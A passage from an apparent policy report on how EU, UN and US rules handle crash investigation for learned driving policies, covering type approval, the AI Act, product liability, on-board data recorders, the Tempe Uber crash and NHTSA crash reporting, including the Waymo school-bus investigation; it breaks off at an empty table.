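Another provision comes closer to requiring a causal explanation. The manufacturer must list every input variable, define its working range and describe "how each variable affects the ADS behaviour". For a modular planner, an engineer can write that a shorter distance to a pedestrian leads to earlier or harder braking. A network that takes images from eight two-megapixel cameras, with three colour values per pixel, receives 48 million numbers per frame, and nobody can describe the effect of each one. The manufacturer will presumably treat "front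 camera image" as one variable and write that the system uses it to detect road users. The regulation does not specify how detailed the description must be, so the authority decides whether that is enough. It could reasonably ask for measurements instead, such as how braking changes when a camera is dark or dirty.

These documentation rules mention learning algorithms only once, where they require a description of the data processing if the system continues to learn. They do not expressly require details of the training data for a policy that stays fixed after release, so a manufacturer that gives such details under 17.6.3 is interpreting an old requirement broadly.

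### Inspection and testing before approval

The authority receives the information document and a formal package that describes the system's functions, layout and safety concept in more detail. The authority must keep this package available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. The hazard analysis is confidential and stays with the manufacturer, which must keep it for the same period. The authority may inspect the analysis at the time of approval and later, for instance at the company's offices.

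The hazard analysis has to cover situations in which the system misunderstands its surroundings, and the decision-making process behind emergency manoeuvres and interactions with other road users. So the authority can read, but not take away, the material most likely to contain a causal explanation. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason for this restriction, but an official who wants to compare a crash with the manufacturer's earlier predictions has to go back to the manufacturer.

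The regulation suggests methods such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back through its possible causes. For a modular system, the branch for "brakes too late for a pedestrian" divides into a missed detection, a wrong forecast and a poor plan, and engineers can estimate how often each occurs. For an end-to-end network, the branch may stop at "network responds too late", unless the developer has kept some intermediate outputs readable.

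The authority spot-checks the argument to establish that it is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has implemented it. It also tests the vehicle on a track and in real traffic. Simulation may support the review but cannot replace the required physical tests. Testers examine the safety concept by feeding in false signals that imitate the failure of individual units. This shows how the vehicle handles a broken camera but would not reveal the blind spot for dark coats, because there every unit is working as designed. The regulation covers missed detections of this sort under "operational safety", and the authority must also check some critical scenarios, such as objects that are difficult to detect, which would include a dummy in a dark coat at dusk.

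The acceptance criteria are more helpful because they require the manufacturer to show that the ADS does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The policy in section 2 met its overall target despite its blind spot for dark coats, but that average would not be enough under the EU criteria. Whether the criteria reveal such a weakness depends largely on how the manufacturer divides up the scenarios. If the catalogue contains "pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk", the company has to compare the policy's failures there with those of human drivers. If it contains only "pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle", the average for that scenario hides the weakness.

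Besides assessing the vehicle, the authority audits the manufacturer's SMS and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It must withdraw the certificate if it finds major problems that the manufacturer does not address immediately. Manufacturers already had to make suitable arrangements with suppliers, and the March 2026 amendment extended this duty to any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the ADS. This plausibly includes firms that label the training data or supply the whole policy. The auditors must be competent in two ISO safety standards and understand the link with cybersecurity, but the regulation does not require them to know anything about machine learning.

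### Reports from vehicles in service

After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authorities and the Commission of any critical occurrence without delay. A critical occurrence is a collision that happens while the ADS is engaged and in which someone needs medical assistance, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold. The manufacturer must also report occurrences that need a remedy within a month, including operation outside the ODD and failure to reach a safe stop when one was necessary.

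A yearly report gives totals per hour or per kilometre driven, the kind of denominator that Consumer Reports sought in the UN rules. It must show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before sale. This comparison is a useful test of the safety case for a learned policy. If the safety case predicted one late braking per 2,500 pedestrians and the fleet records one per 800, something in the tests or the simulator was wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

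When manufacturers modify the system to deal with a significant new safety problem, they must also describe any unanticipated scenarios. The authorities may request the data behind any report. Unlike the UN draft, the reporting rules do not expressly require manufacturers to give a root cause.

### How the AI Act reaches vehicles

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), these include AI used as a safety component in a product that needs third-party approval. A driving policy fits this description because its failure endangers people.

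Three of the Act's articles look relevant to explaining a crash. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in those decisions.

None of the three binds the maker of an ADS directly. The Act divides product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. The high-risk duties apply in full or almost in full to products covered by Section A, such as medical devices. Vehicle type-approval law is in Section B, where Article 2(2) limits what applies. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that under the current wording only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles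 102 to 112 apply. A few provisions on supervised testing schemes will also apply once vehicle law incorporates the high-risk requirements. Even if Article 86 applied, it would not help the injured pedestrian, because it concerns decisions that organisations make using systems on a separate list, in fields such as recruitment and credit.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements can still affect vehicle rules indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amended the two main EU vehicle laws so that the Commission must take those requirements "into account" when it writes certain new rules on AI safety components, though this wording leaves it considerable freedom. Regulation 2022/1426 is based on one of the amended provisions, so AI-specific duties on logging and transparency are most likely to appear in a future amendment to it. The March 2026 amendment came five months before the AI Act's general date of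 application, and its recitals do not refer to the Act.

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union enacted a revised version the following July as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main addition for vehicles is Article 60a, which lets member states set up frameworks for testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions. The law also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that serve only comfort or efficiency, but the definition still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

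The recitals state that the laws in Section B will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but they give no date for vehicles. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but also required the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028.

The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products begin on that date, so European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as taking full effect in 2028. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives "vehicle safety components" as an example of what the duties will cover. That example is hard to reconcile with Article 2(2), which keeps those duties from ever applying directly to type-approved vehicles.

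### Disclosure and presumptions in court

A person injured by an automated vehicle may have more success under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The old rules still cover earlier products, but the directive's preamble treats a substantial modification through a software update as a new release, so an older car with a retrained policy might come under the new rules.

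The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer of a defective component can be liable alongside the vehicle's manufacturer. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

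Two provisions address the imbalance of information described in section 1. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. In certain circumstances, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both, leaving the defendant to rebut the presumption. A separate proposal would have created similar tools for negligence claims involving AI, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

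### The pedestrian's claim

Suppose the car that hit the pedestrian at dusk went on sale in 2027, and she sues its manufacturer. She has hospital records and a passer-by's video, which shows that 1.2 seconds passed before the car began to brake. This evidence should be enough to make her claim plausible.

She asks for the car's own video and planned paths, the results of the company's dusk tests broken down by clothing, and the hazard analysis the manufacturer holds for the approval authority. The court will limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and may restrict who sees the trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost is reasonable. This matters for a neural network because she could learn nothing from a file of millions of parameters. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must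 presume the car was defective.

If the company instead complies, she might argue that the car broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of injury. Proving this would also lead to a presumption of defect. Regulation 2022/1426 requires "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians, including those hidden from view. The car passed a parked van at 50 km/h, although at 40 km/h it would have stopped in time. She can make this argument from the car's behaviour alone. The company will reply that 50 km/h was a normal speed for the street, and that the approval authority accepted how the vehicle drives.

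If that argument fails, she can rely on the system's complexity. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if, despite the disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or the link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and states that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. To show that a defect is likely, she could use the company's own test results, which may well persuade a court if they show that the policy yields far less reliably to people in dark coats at dusk than to anyone else. Her case would be much weaker if the company had never broken down its results by clothing, and the directive does not clearly require it to run new tests for her.

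The link between the defect and her injury is easier to establish. If late braking is the defect, she only has to show that earlier braking would have prevented the collision, which she can calculate from the car's speed and its distance from her. The calculation is the same whether the network failed to detect her or predicted that she would wait.

The company can try to rebut the presumptions by showing that a competent and careful driver would have reacted later and hit her at a higher speed. It might also argue that its fleet injures fewer pedestrians per kilometre than human drivers do, although how much weight courts will give an average is uncertain when the complaint concerns one recurring situation. A faithful causal explanation could also help, for example by tracing the delay to something other than the policy, and because the burden has shifted, being unable to provide one now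 puts the company at a disadvantage.

Finally, the company could argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so the company's own ignorance is not a defence. A track test with a dummy in a dark coat would have exposed this fault. Member states may also exclude the defence under certain conditions.

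## Data a vehicle must record for crash reconstruction

The injured pedestrian's claim depended on video that a passer-by happened to film. Without it, nearly all the evidence about the 1.2 seconds before the car braked would have had to come from the car. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary industry practice, is based on the same concern that, without a human driver, there may be no witness to a collision.

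Two kinds of on-board recorder can supply evidence for reconstructing a crash. An event data recorder (EDR) records the vehicle's motion and the state of its seat belts and airbags around the time of a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the driving system was doing.

### How an event data recorder works

While a car is running, its event data recorder (EDR) holds the last few seconds of readings in temporary memory and continually overwrites them. When the car's speed changes very suddenly or an airbag deploys, the recorder copies those readings into permanent memory and adds readings from the crash. Investigators download the record with a special tool, often through the car's diagnostic port.

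In the United States, the federal rule 49 CFR Part 563 standardises what an event data recorder (EDR) must store if a manufacturer chooses to fit one. The basic list includes speed, throttle and braking, recorded twice per second for the five seconds before the crash, as well as the driver's seat belt status and airbag timing. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the pre-crash period to 20 seconds, at ten readings per second, starting in September 2027 for most manufacturers.

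The European Union requires event data recorders (EDRs) in new cars under UN Regulation No. 160. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle identification number, location, date and time, and any information about the driver from the data it covers. It also does not require manufacturers to add sensors for readings the car cannot otherwise provide.

An EDR may record nothing at all when a car hits a pedestrian. Under Part 563, the trigger is a speed change of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag deployment. Suppose the car in the hypothetical crash weighs 2,000 kg and the pedestrian 70 kg. If the car hits her at 31 km/h and carries her forward, the impact slows it by

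$$31 \times \frac{70}{2000 + 70} \approx 1 \text{ km/h}$$

Braking at 7 metres per second squared reduces the car's speed by another 3.8 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total is under 5 km/h, so the recorder would not trigger unless an airbag fired. Regulation No. 160 adds a trigger for systems that protect people outside the car, such as a bonnet that pops up on impact, but this helps only if the car has one. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), which summarises work by the transport research company TRL for the British government, gives collisions with pedestrians and cyclists that the recorder misses as one reason for having a DSSAD as well.

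### Flags and time series

A DSSAD can store two kinds of data. The simpler kind is a timestamped flag, a single entry with a code for what happened and the time it happened. Typical flags mark when the ADS was switched on, asked a person to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision.

Flags are mainly useful for establishing who was driving. Chen and Hynd explain that in Britain, if a flag showed that the ADS was in control, the company legally responsible for the ADS would be liable instead of the person in the car. WP.29 was mainly concerned with who was driving when it wrote Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, which requires a DSSAD that stores only flags. A lane-keeping system hands control back to a driver, and after a crash the manufacturer and the driver may each blame the other.

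When a trigger occurs, the DSSAD stores time-series data, which are repeated readings such as the car's speed several times a second. These data show how the ADS responded, and investigators can compare that response with what the manufacturer claimed in its safety case.

In the hypothetical crash, the flags would show that the ADS was active and that it began an emergency manoeuvre shortly before the collision. They would not establish the 1.2-second delay, because no flag marks when the pedestrian came into view. Regulation No. 157 also allows an error of one second in each timestamp, which is longer than the roughly 0.7 seconds the car braked before it hit her. A speed trace would show precisely when the braking began, but investigators would still need images of the street to work out when the car should have braked.

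### What the rules require

WP.29 endorsed guidelines for a fuller DSSAD in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The drafting group then moved the DSSAD provisions into Annex 6 of the GTR and Annex 8 of Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. The table compares that annex with Regulation No. 157, the US rule and the 2022 text of the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles.

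| | UN Regulation No. 157 | UN Regulation No. 185, Annex 8 | EU Regulation 2022/1426, Annex II, section 9 | US rule, 49 CFR Part 563 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | DSSAD | DSSAD | A log of ADS events, linked to the EDR | EDR, if the manufacturer fits one |
| Trigger | Each listed event | Each listed event for flags; a collision, for example, for time series | Each listed event | A speed change of 8 km/h within 150 ms, or an airbag deployment |
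| Data | Flags for activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and failures | Flags for activation, ODD exits and fallback; time series of vehicle motion and sensor information; images | Flags for activation, emergency operation, detected collisions and failures, among others | Speed, throttle, brakes, belts and airbags |
| Time window | None, since flags mark single moments | Images from 7 s before to 7 s after the trigger | None, since flags mark single moments | 5 s before the crash, or 20 s under the 2024 amendment |
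| Storage | New entries replace the oldest; data must survive standard crash tests | On or off the vehicle | Recommended capacity of 2,500 timestamps, for about six months of use | Locked after an airbag deployment |
| Tampering | Protection is compulsory | The guidance covers data security | Protection is compulsory, including against erasure | No requirement |
| Access | Standard interface; national law decides who may read the data | Interface that follows a public standard; activation data also on the vehicle's display | Manufacturer must provide instructions | Download tool must be commercially available |
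| Software version | Identifiable for each event | GlobalAutoRegs mentions none | Identifiable for each event | No requirement |

The memory capacity recommended in the EU regulation allows about 14 timestamps a day. This is enough for a robotaxi whose ADS is switched on in the morning and off at night, but a vehicle that often sends requests for help to remote staff could fill it much sooner.

None of the rules fully settles who may read the data. The US rule ensures that a tool for reading it is on sale, but a separate 2015 federal law makes the data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, so investigators usually need that person's consent or a court order. Under the guidance on Regulation No. 185, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, anyone with the right equipment should be able to connect to the recorder, and people in the vehicle should be able to see when the ADS was switched on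 or off, but data protection law may restrict the timestamps.

Under the EU regulation, where a record must not identify the vehicle, its user or its owner, the European Commission replaces the time of each event with the interval between that event and the moment the event data recorder (EDR) was triggered. Investigators can still order the events and measure the time between them without learning the date.

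### Fourteen seconds of images

The draft of Regulation No. 185 that went to WP.29 in March 2026 had a table of time-series data that left blank whether images were compulsory. In April the group working on recorders agreed to enter "Mandatory", with a window from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group made the same correction to the GTR. GlobalAutoRegs lists the insertion among the final changes to Annex 8 before the June vote.

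For a learned policy, images may be the most valuable item in the annex because they show the scene whether or not the policy interpreted it correctly. In the hypothetical crash, they would show the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, and a speed trace would show the car holding 50 km/h for another 1.2 seconds. Investigators could then reconstruct the crash without relying on the passer-by.

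These data did not show whether the network failed to detect her or detected her and expected her to wait. A list of detected objects would help distinguish the two cases, and the drafting group discussed this subject at length. *DSSAD* (2026), a February proposal by the EC, Germany, the Netherlands, and the UK, specifically addressed "detected objects" and the precision of the data. A modular system already has such a list, but a purely end-to-end system may not. If regulators follow the principle of the EDR rule, which does not require manufacturers to create missing readings, an end-to-end developer could lawfully leave the fields for detected objects blank.

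The recorder also has to detect that a collision has occurred. Hitting a pedestrian barely changes the car's speed, so a DSSAD that infers collisions from motion alone could miss one, just as an EDR can. If it relies on the driving system's perception instead, a failure to detect people in dark coats could cause both the crash and the missing record.

The 7 seconds after the trigger may also not be enough if a vehicle stops and then moves off again, or if its remote operators become involved. In September 2026, Britain raised the wider problem of recording after a controlled stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the British paper gives three options for recording after certain systems leave their ODD.

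### Model version, sensor input, internal states and rejected plans

To investigate why a network acted as it did, an engineer would ideally also want the exact version of the model, all its sensor data, the internal states it computed in reaching a decision, and the alternative actions it evaluated but did not select. The rules cover the model version reasonably well but hardly cover the rest.

Regulation No. 157 requires the software present at each recorded event to be identifiable from its version or a software identification number. The EU regulation has an equivalent number, defined by the manufacturer, for the software relevant to the approval. Such a number does not always identify the exact network, because UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires a new one only if a change leads to a new or extended approval. Two slightly different networks could therefore share a number.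 The manufacturer must keep a register of the software behind each number, which investigators could use to narrow down the version. The reassessment of each retrained version should also leave records.

None of the four rules requires a vehicle to record the full sensor input. The images recorded under Regulation No. 185 come much closer to it, but a network may receive pictures from eight cameras along with radar and lidar data, and a recording clear enough for a person to watch may lack details that affected the network. For example, compression alone could remove the faint outline of a dark coat against a van.

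Regulation No. 157, the EU regulation and Part 563 do not mention internal states or rejected plans. For the newer recorder, GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists events, vehicle dynamics and sensor information, but not internal states or rejected plans. The Commission submitted a paper on DSSAD data for end-to-end systems in March 2025, which GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists among the group's documents, so the drafters had been alerted to the problem more than a year before the vote.

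### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The best-known investigation of an automated vehicle shows how much recorded data can contribute. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

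Uber's system was modular and gave each object it detected a class, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle". The car logged the modules' intermediate results because it was a development vehicle, not because any recorder rule required it. The table condenses the NTSB's timeline and shows whether a purely end-to-end system, which outputs only a planned path, would produce each entry.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's log | In an end-to-end system's log? |
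|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classes her as a vehicle | No |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her as an unknown object; the system predicts that she will stay still | No |
| 4.2 | Class changes to vehicle; prediction is again stationary | No |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Class alternates between vehicle and unknown; prediction alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane | No |
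| 2.6 to 2.5 | Class changes to bicycle; prediction is first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 | Class changes to unknown, partly in the car's lane; the system plans a path around her | Only the planned path |
| 1.2 | Class changes to bicycle, fully in the car's lane; the path around her no longer works, and a one-second delay on braking begins | Only the new path, and the delay if it is a separate program |
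| 0.2 | The delay ends; the car starts to slow and sounds an alert | Yes |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel | Yes |

The log shows that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away, which rules out a failure to pick her up in the dark. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h for most of those 5.6 seconds and hit her at about 63 km/h.

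Whenever the system changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded the history of her movement and so could not calculate her speed. As a result, it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was, although she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they designed the system to hold back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. This delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point would not have stopped the car in time, but would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h, ignoring the time brakes need to build up force.

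Despite these findings, the NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The log helped support the criticism of Uber because it showed that the company had put a system with foreseeable weaknesses on public roads and relied on a person to make up for them.

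With an end-to-end system, investigators would lose every entry before 1.5 seconds and most of the next two. They could still establish from images and speed data that the car responded far too late. But they would have no changing object classifications to suggest that the object's history had been lost, and no line of code that discarded it. A trained network might similarly forget how an object had moved whenever its appearance changed, even though no one designed it to.

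The simplest way to fill some of these gaps in an end-to-end system is to add readable outputs, as Waymo does. The resulting log would look much like Uber's but would be weaker evidence. Uber's planner received only Herzberg's class and predicted movement, so errors in those entries necessarily affected the plan. Waymo's paths also depend on embeddings, so an error in the readable outputs might not affect the path.

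### The case for recording more

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's October 2026 paper on end-to-end systems lists difficult root cause analysis, limited visibility into decisions, and trouble reproducing behaviour as problems. Better records would help with all three, and some would take very little memory.

A digital fingerprint of the network, a short code that changes if any of the network's parameters changes, takes up only 32 bytes. Rejected plans also take little storage in some designs. The model in *AXE* chooses among 8,192 fixed candidate paths, so a recorder only has to store a score for each. At four bytes per score and ten decisions per second, a 14-second window takes up about 4.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph.

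Full camera input is much larger. For the eight-camera network in section 3, 14 seconds of input at ten frames per second takes up about 6.7 gigabytes before compression. Storing that much is manageable for an occasional crash, but recording continuously would fill 1.7 terabytes every hour.

A vehicle that stores the network's input may not need to store most internal states, because engineers can recompute them by running the same network on the same input. If the network carries information forward from earlier seconds, they also need its memory at the start of the recorded window. A practical rule for end-to-end systems could therefore require vehicles to record the fingerprint, the input with little or no compression, and that initial memory. Developers would not have to make any of it readable.

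Storage becomes a more serious objection if the trigger fires too often. The international carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA raise this objection for lorries and buses in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). They consider sudden deceleration an unreliable sign of a crash, and too sensitive a trigger if the vehicle has to keep time-series data for several months. A bus that brakes sharply five times a day would produce about 900 recordings in six months, or 6 terabytes of camera data at the rate above. The associations prefer to use a detected collision as the trigger, together with either an optional airbag-system trigger or a new independent trigger.

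But a narrow trigger fails to capture near-misses, which are often the first evidence of a fault. In minutes published with the Japanese Digital Agency's *Study of Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in the AI Era* (2024), committee member Hatano, presenting work with the country's carmakers' association, described an automated car following another car that suddenly brakes. The gap shrinks before the automated car brakes and triggers its recorder. Data from that moment alone would not explain what had happened. He warned that indiscriminate recording would produce a lot of useless data, but acknowledged that a trigger chosen in advance may never fire in an unforeseen situation. When another member suggested that fixed triggers would miss a lot, he agreed that they would need revising with experience.

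In late 2025, the Commission proposed a recording trigger based on time-to-collision, which would capture some near-misses. This trigger is weak for learned policies because the vehicle can calculate time-to-collision only for road users it has detected. If the vehicle passes close to a pedestrian in a dark coat whom its network hasn't detected, it will neither brake nor start recording. A separate detection system or occasional random recordings would reduce this problem.

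The privacy objections are also substantial. Street images include bystanders who never agreed to ride in the car, and a robotaxi's location data can reveal where its passengers live. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft GTR gives "authorized entities" access to DSSAD data without defining them or specifying what legal process they must follow. It points out that vehicle data in the United States raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and it opposes making location data available through the infotainment screen. Clear rules on access would answer most of these objections. A short recording around a crash is also much less intrusive than the continuous video that many developers already collect to train their networks.

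The Alliance's worry about plaintiffs' lawyers also applies to DSSAD data. Litigation is costly for manufacturers, but that is a weak reason not to keep evidence of how someone was injured. A fuller record could also clear a manufacturer whose vehicle responded properly.

The Alliance notes that, according to the GTR's own preamble, quantitative data on cost are lacking. It expects storing and managing records to burden small companies most. Chen and Hynd tried to limit that burden when they helped specify the British proposals. They asked collision investigators to divide possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves", checked that vehicles could supply the priority items, and used invented crashes to show why each was necessary.

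Japan wants a similar demonstration of need before regulators expand the EDR rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it argues that the availability of more data alone does not justify a new requirement, and that regulators should first identify a problem with the existing ones. The Tempe log partly meets this test for automated driving, because a purely end-to-end system would lack the entries that revealed the lost movement history. But the log covers only one crash and does not show how often investigators would need such entries or whether the proposed substitutes would work as well.

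GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* lists proposals from Japan and the Commission for additional DSSAD data elements in the second phase of the rules. In a later update on end-to-end systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan reported a common view among governments and industry that Regulation No. 185 generally suits these systems and that they should not be treated as a special case. Japan still wants to explore explainability as a basis for root cause analysis and repairs, and to discuss whether this requires amending the Regulation or only revising guidance.

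## Crash reports and investigations in the United States

NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, so it learns how a policy drives mostly from crash reports, complaints, news stories and its own questions to companies. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency once heard of crashes involving driving automation only haphazardly, through the media, the police or companies that chose to contact it. Since 2021 the agency has relied on Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025.

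### Which crashes companies must report

The order names 106 companies that make vehicles, supply automated driving technology or operate fleets. It covers both ADS and supervised driver assistance at SAE Level 2. Tesla therefore has to report crashes involving its supervised system as well as its robotaxis. Private owners and independent dealers have no duty to report.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers a crash if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Even a failed attempt to engage the system during that period counts. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact. The operator may also have to report a crash in which the automated vehicle hit nothing, for example if it braked so abruptly that the car behind swerved into a wall.

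| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Yes | Yes | Five days after the company has notice |
| A vehicle towed away | Yes | No | Five days after notice |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Yes | No | 15th of the following month |
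| Less damage, if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | Yes | No | 15th of the following month |

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. They now have five. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defends the longer deadline on the grounds that the agency often took several days to begin its own follow-up, and that most companies called immediately about notable crashes anyway. Companies must update a five-day report if they receive important new information, but they do not have to look for it. They can be fined up to $27,874 per day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

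### A form with no field for cause

The report form identifies the vehicle and its software version. It also covers whether the system was engaged, how the vehicle was moving before the crash, what it hit, the worst injury, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD) and what data are available. The company then writes a narrative of events before, during and after the crash. The form has no field for the cause, though the company may choose to discuss it in the narrative.

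If the hypothetical crash from section 1 happened in the United States, the company would have five days to report it. In the report's narrative, the company could accurately write that a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van and that the vehicle braked before hitting her. It could omit the 1.2 seconds before braking began, and it would probably not mention whether the network had detected her.

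Initial reports can reasonably omit an explanation of a neural network's decision, because a company that had to provide one within five days would often be guessing. NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

The reports are much less useful for comparing companies. By NHTSA's count, companies reported 517 alleged ADS crashes and 787 alleged Level 2 crashes between 16 June and 31 December 2025. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the totals. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* adds that a company with good telemetry may report more crashes because it learns of more of them.

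Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the narrative. These are probably the most useful fields for outsiders studying a learned policy. For instance, they could use the software version to check whether crashes became more common after an update. NHTSA still receives the information, but independent researchers may not. In 2025 Tesla kept the narratives of its robotaxi crashes confidential, while Waymo generally let NHTSA publish the narratives it submitted.

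### The 2026 renewal and its critics

Federal agencies need clearance from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information like these crash reports. In March 2026 NHTSA proposed a three-year renewal of its clearance. It received 14 comments, decided to keep the order in its current form, and asked the budget office in May to approve the renewal. Renewal would not extend the order itself, which runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. NHTSA is drafting a regulation that would make the reporting duties more permanent.

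Consumer Reports supports the renewal but objects to confidential narratives, arguing that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be secret. It also criticises the rule that a company's duty to report begins only when it has "notice" of a crash, which may give carmakers a reason not to collect crash data. Ford, for example, learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise driver assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford was already collecting data from its vehicles to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company with the technical ability to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify and report incidents.

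The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) opposes the order in its current form. It wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems, which were available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025, and to exclude minor property damage. It would accept a national database if states and cities could no longer require separate reports.

The Alliance also argues that NHTSA's estimate of 3,704 Level 2 reports a year is too low. The early figures suggest it is too high, since 787 crashes in six and a half months is a rate of about 1,440 a year. The Alliance's argument about cost is better, because carmakers have to check every crash they hear about to determine whether the order applies. They submitted an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year to NHTSA between 2018 and 2022.

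The Alliance's proposal to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds is harder to justify. If a driver assistance system steered into the wrong lane and the driver took control eight seconds before hitting an oncoming car, the carmaker would not have to report the crash under the five-second window. The Alliance bases its proposal on UN Regulation No. 171, which covers only driver assistance, but would apply the shorter window to ADS as well.

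Minor crashes can also reveal faults. In 2025 Waymo recalled software after its vehicles hit gates, chains and similar barriers, although none of these collisions injured anyone.

### The Waymo school-bus case

A federal defect investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the company a legally binding information request. If the problem appears serious, the agency can begin a more detailed engineering analysis, or the company may file a recall. A software recall often requires only a formal report and a remote update. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query.

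On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus. The car hit nothing, so the order did not require Waymo to report the incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation on 17 October, lists one media report and no complaints or crashes. The agency still thought earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week.

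On 5 November, Waymo assured Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district later wrote that it had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo told NHTSA that the update did not reach every vehicle until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved older software.

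The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November, Topka emailed the company on NHTSA's behalf to ask whether it would do so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused. The company believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

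A week earlier, NHTSA had sent the information request described in section 1, with answers due by 20 January. The agency asked for video, an account of each decision, and material that would help it look for a pattern.

| Subject | What NHTSA requested | What the answer could show |
|---|---|---|
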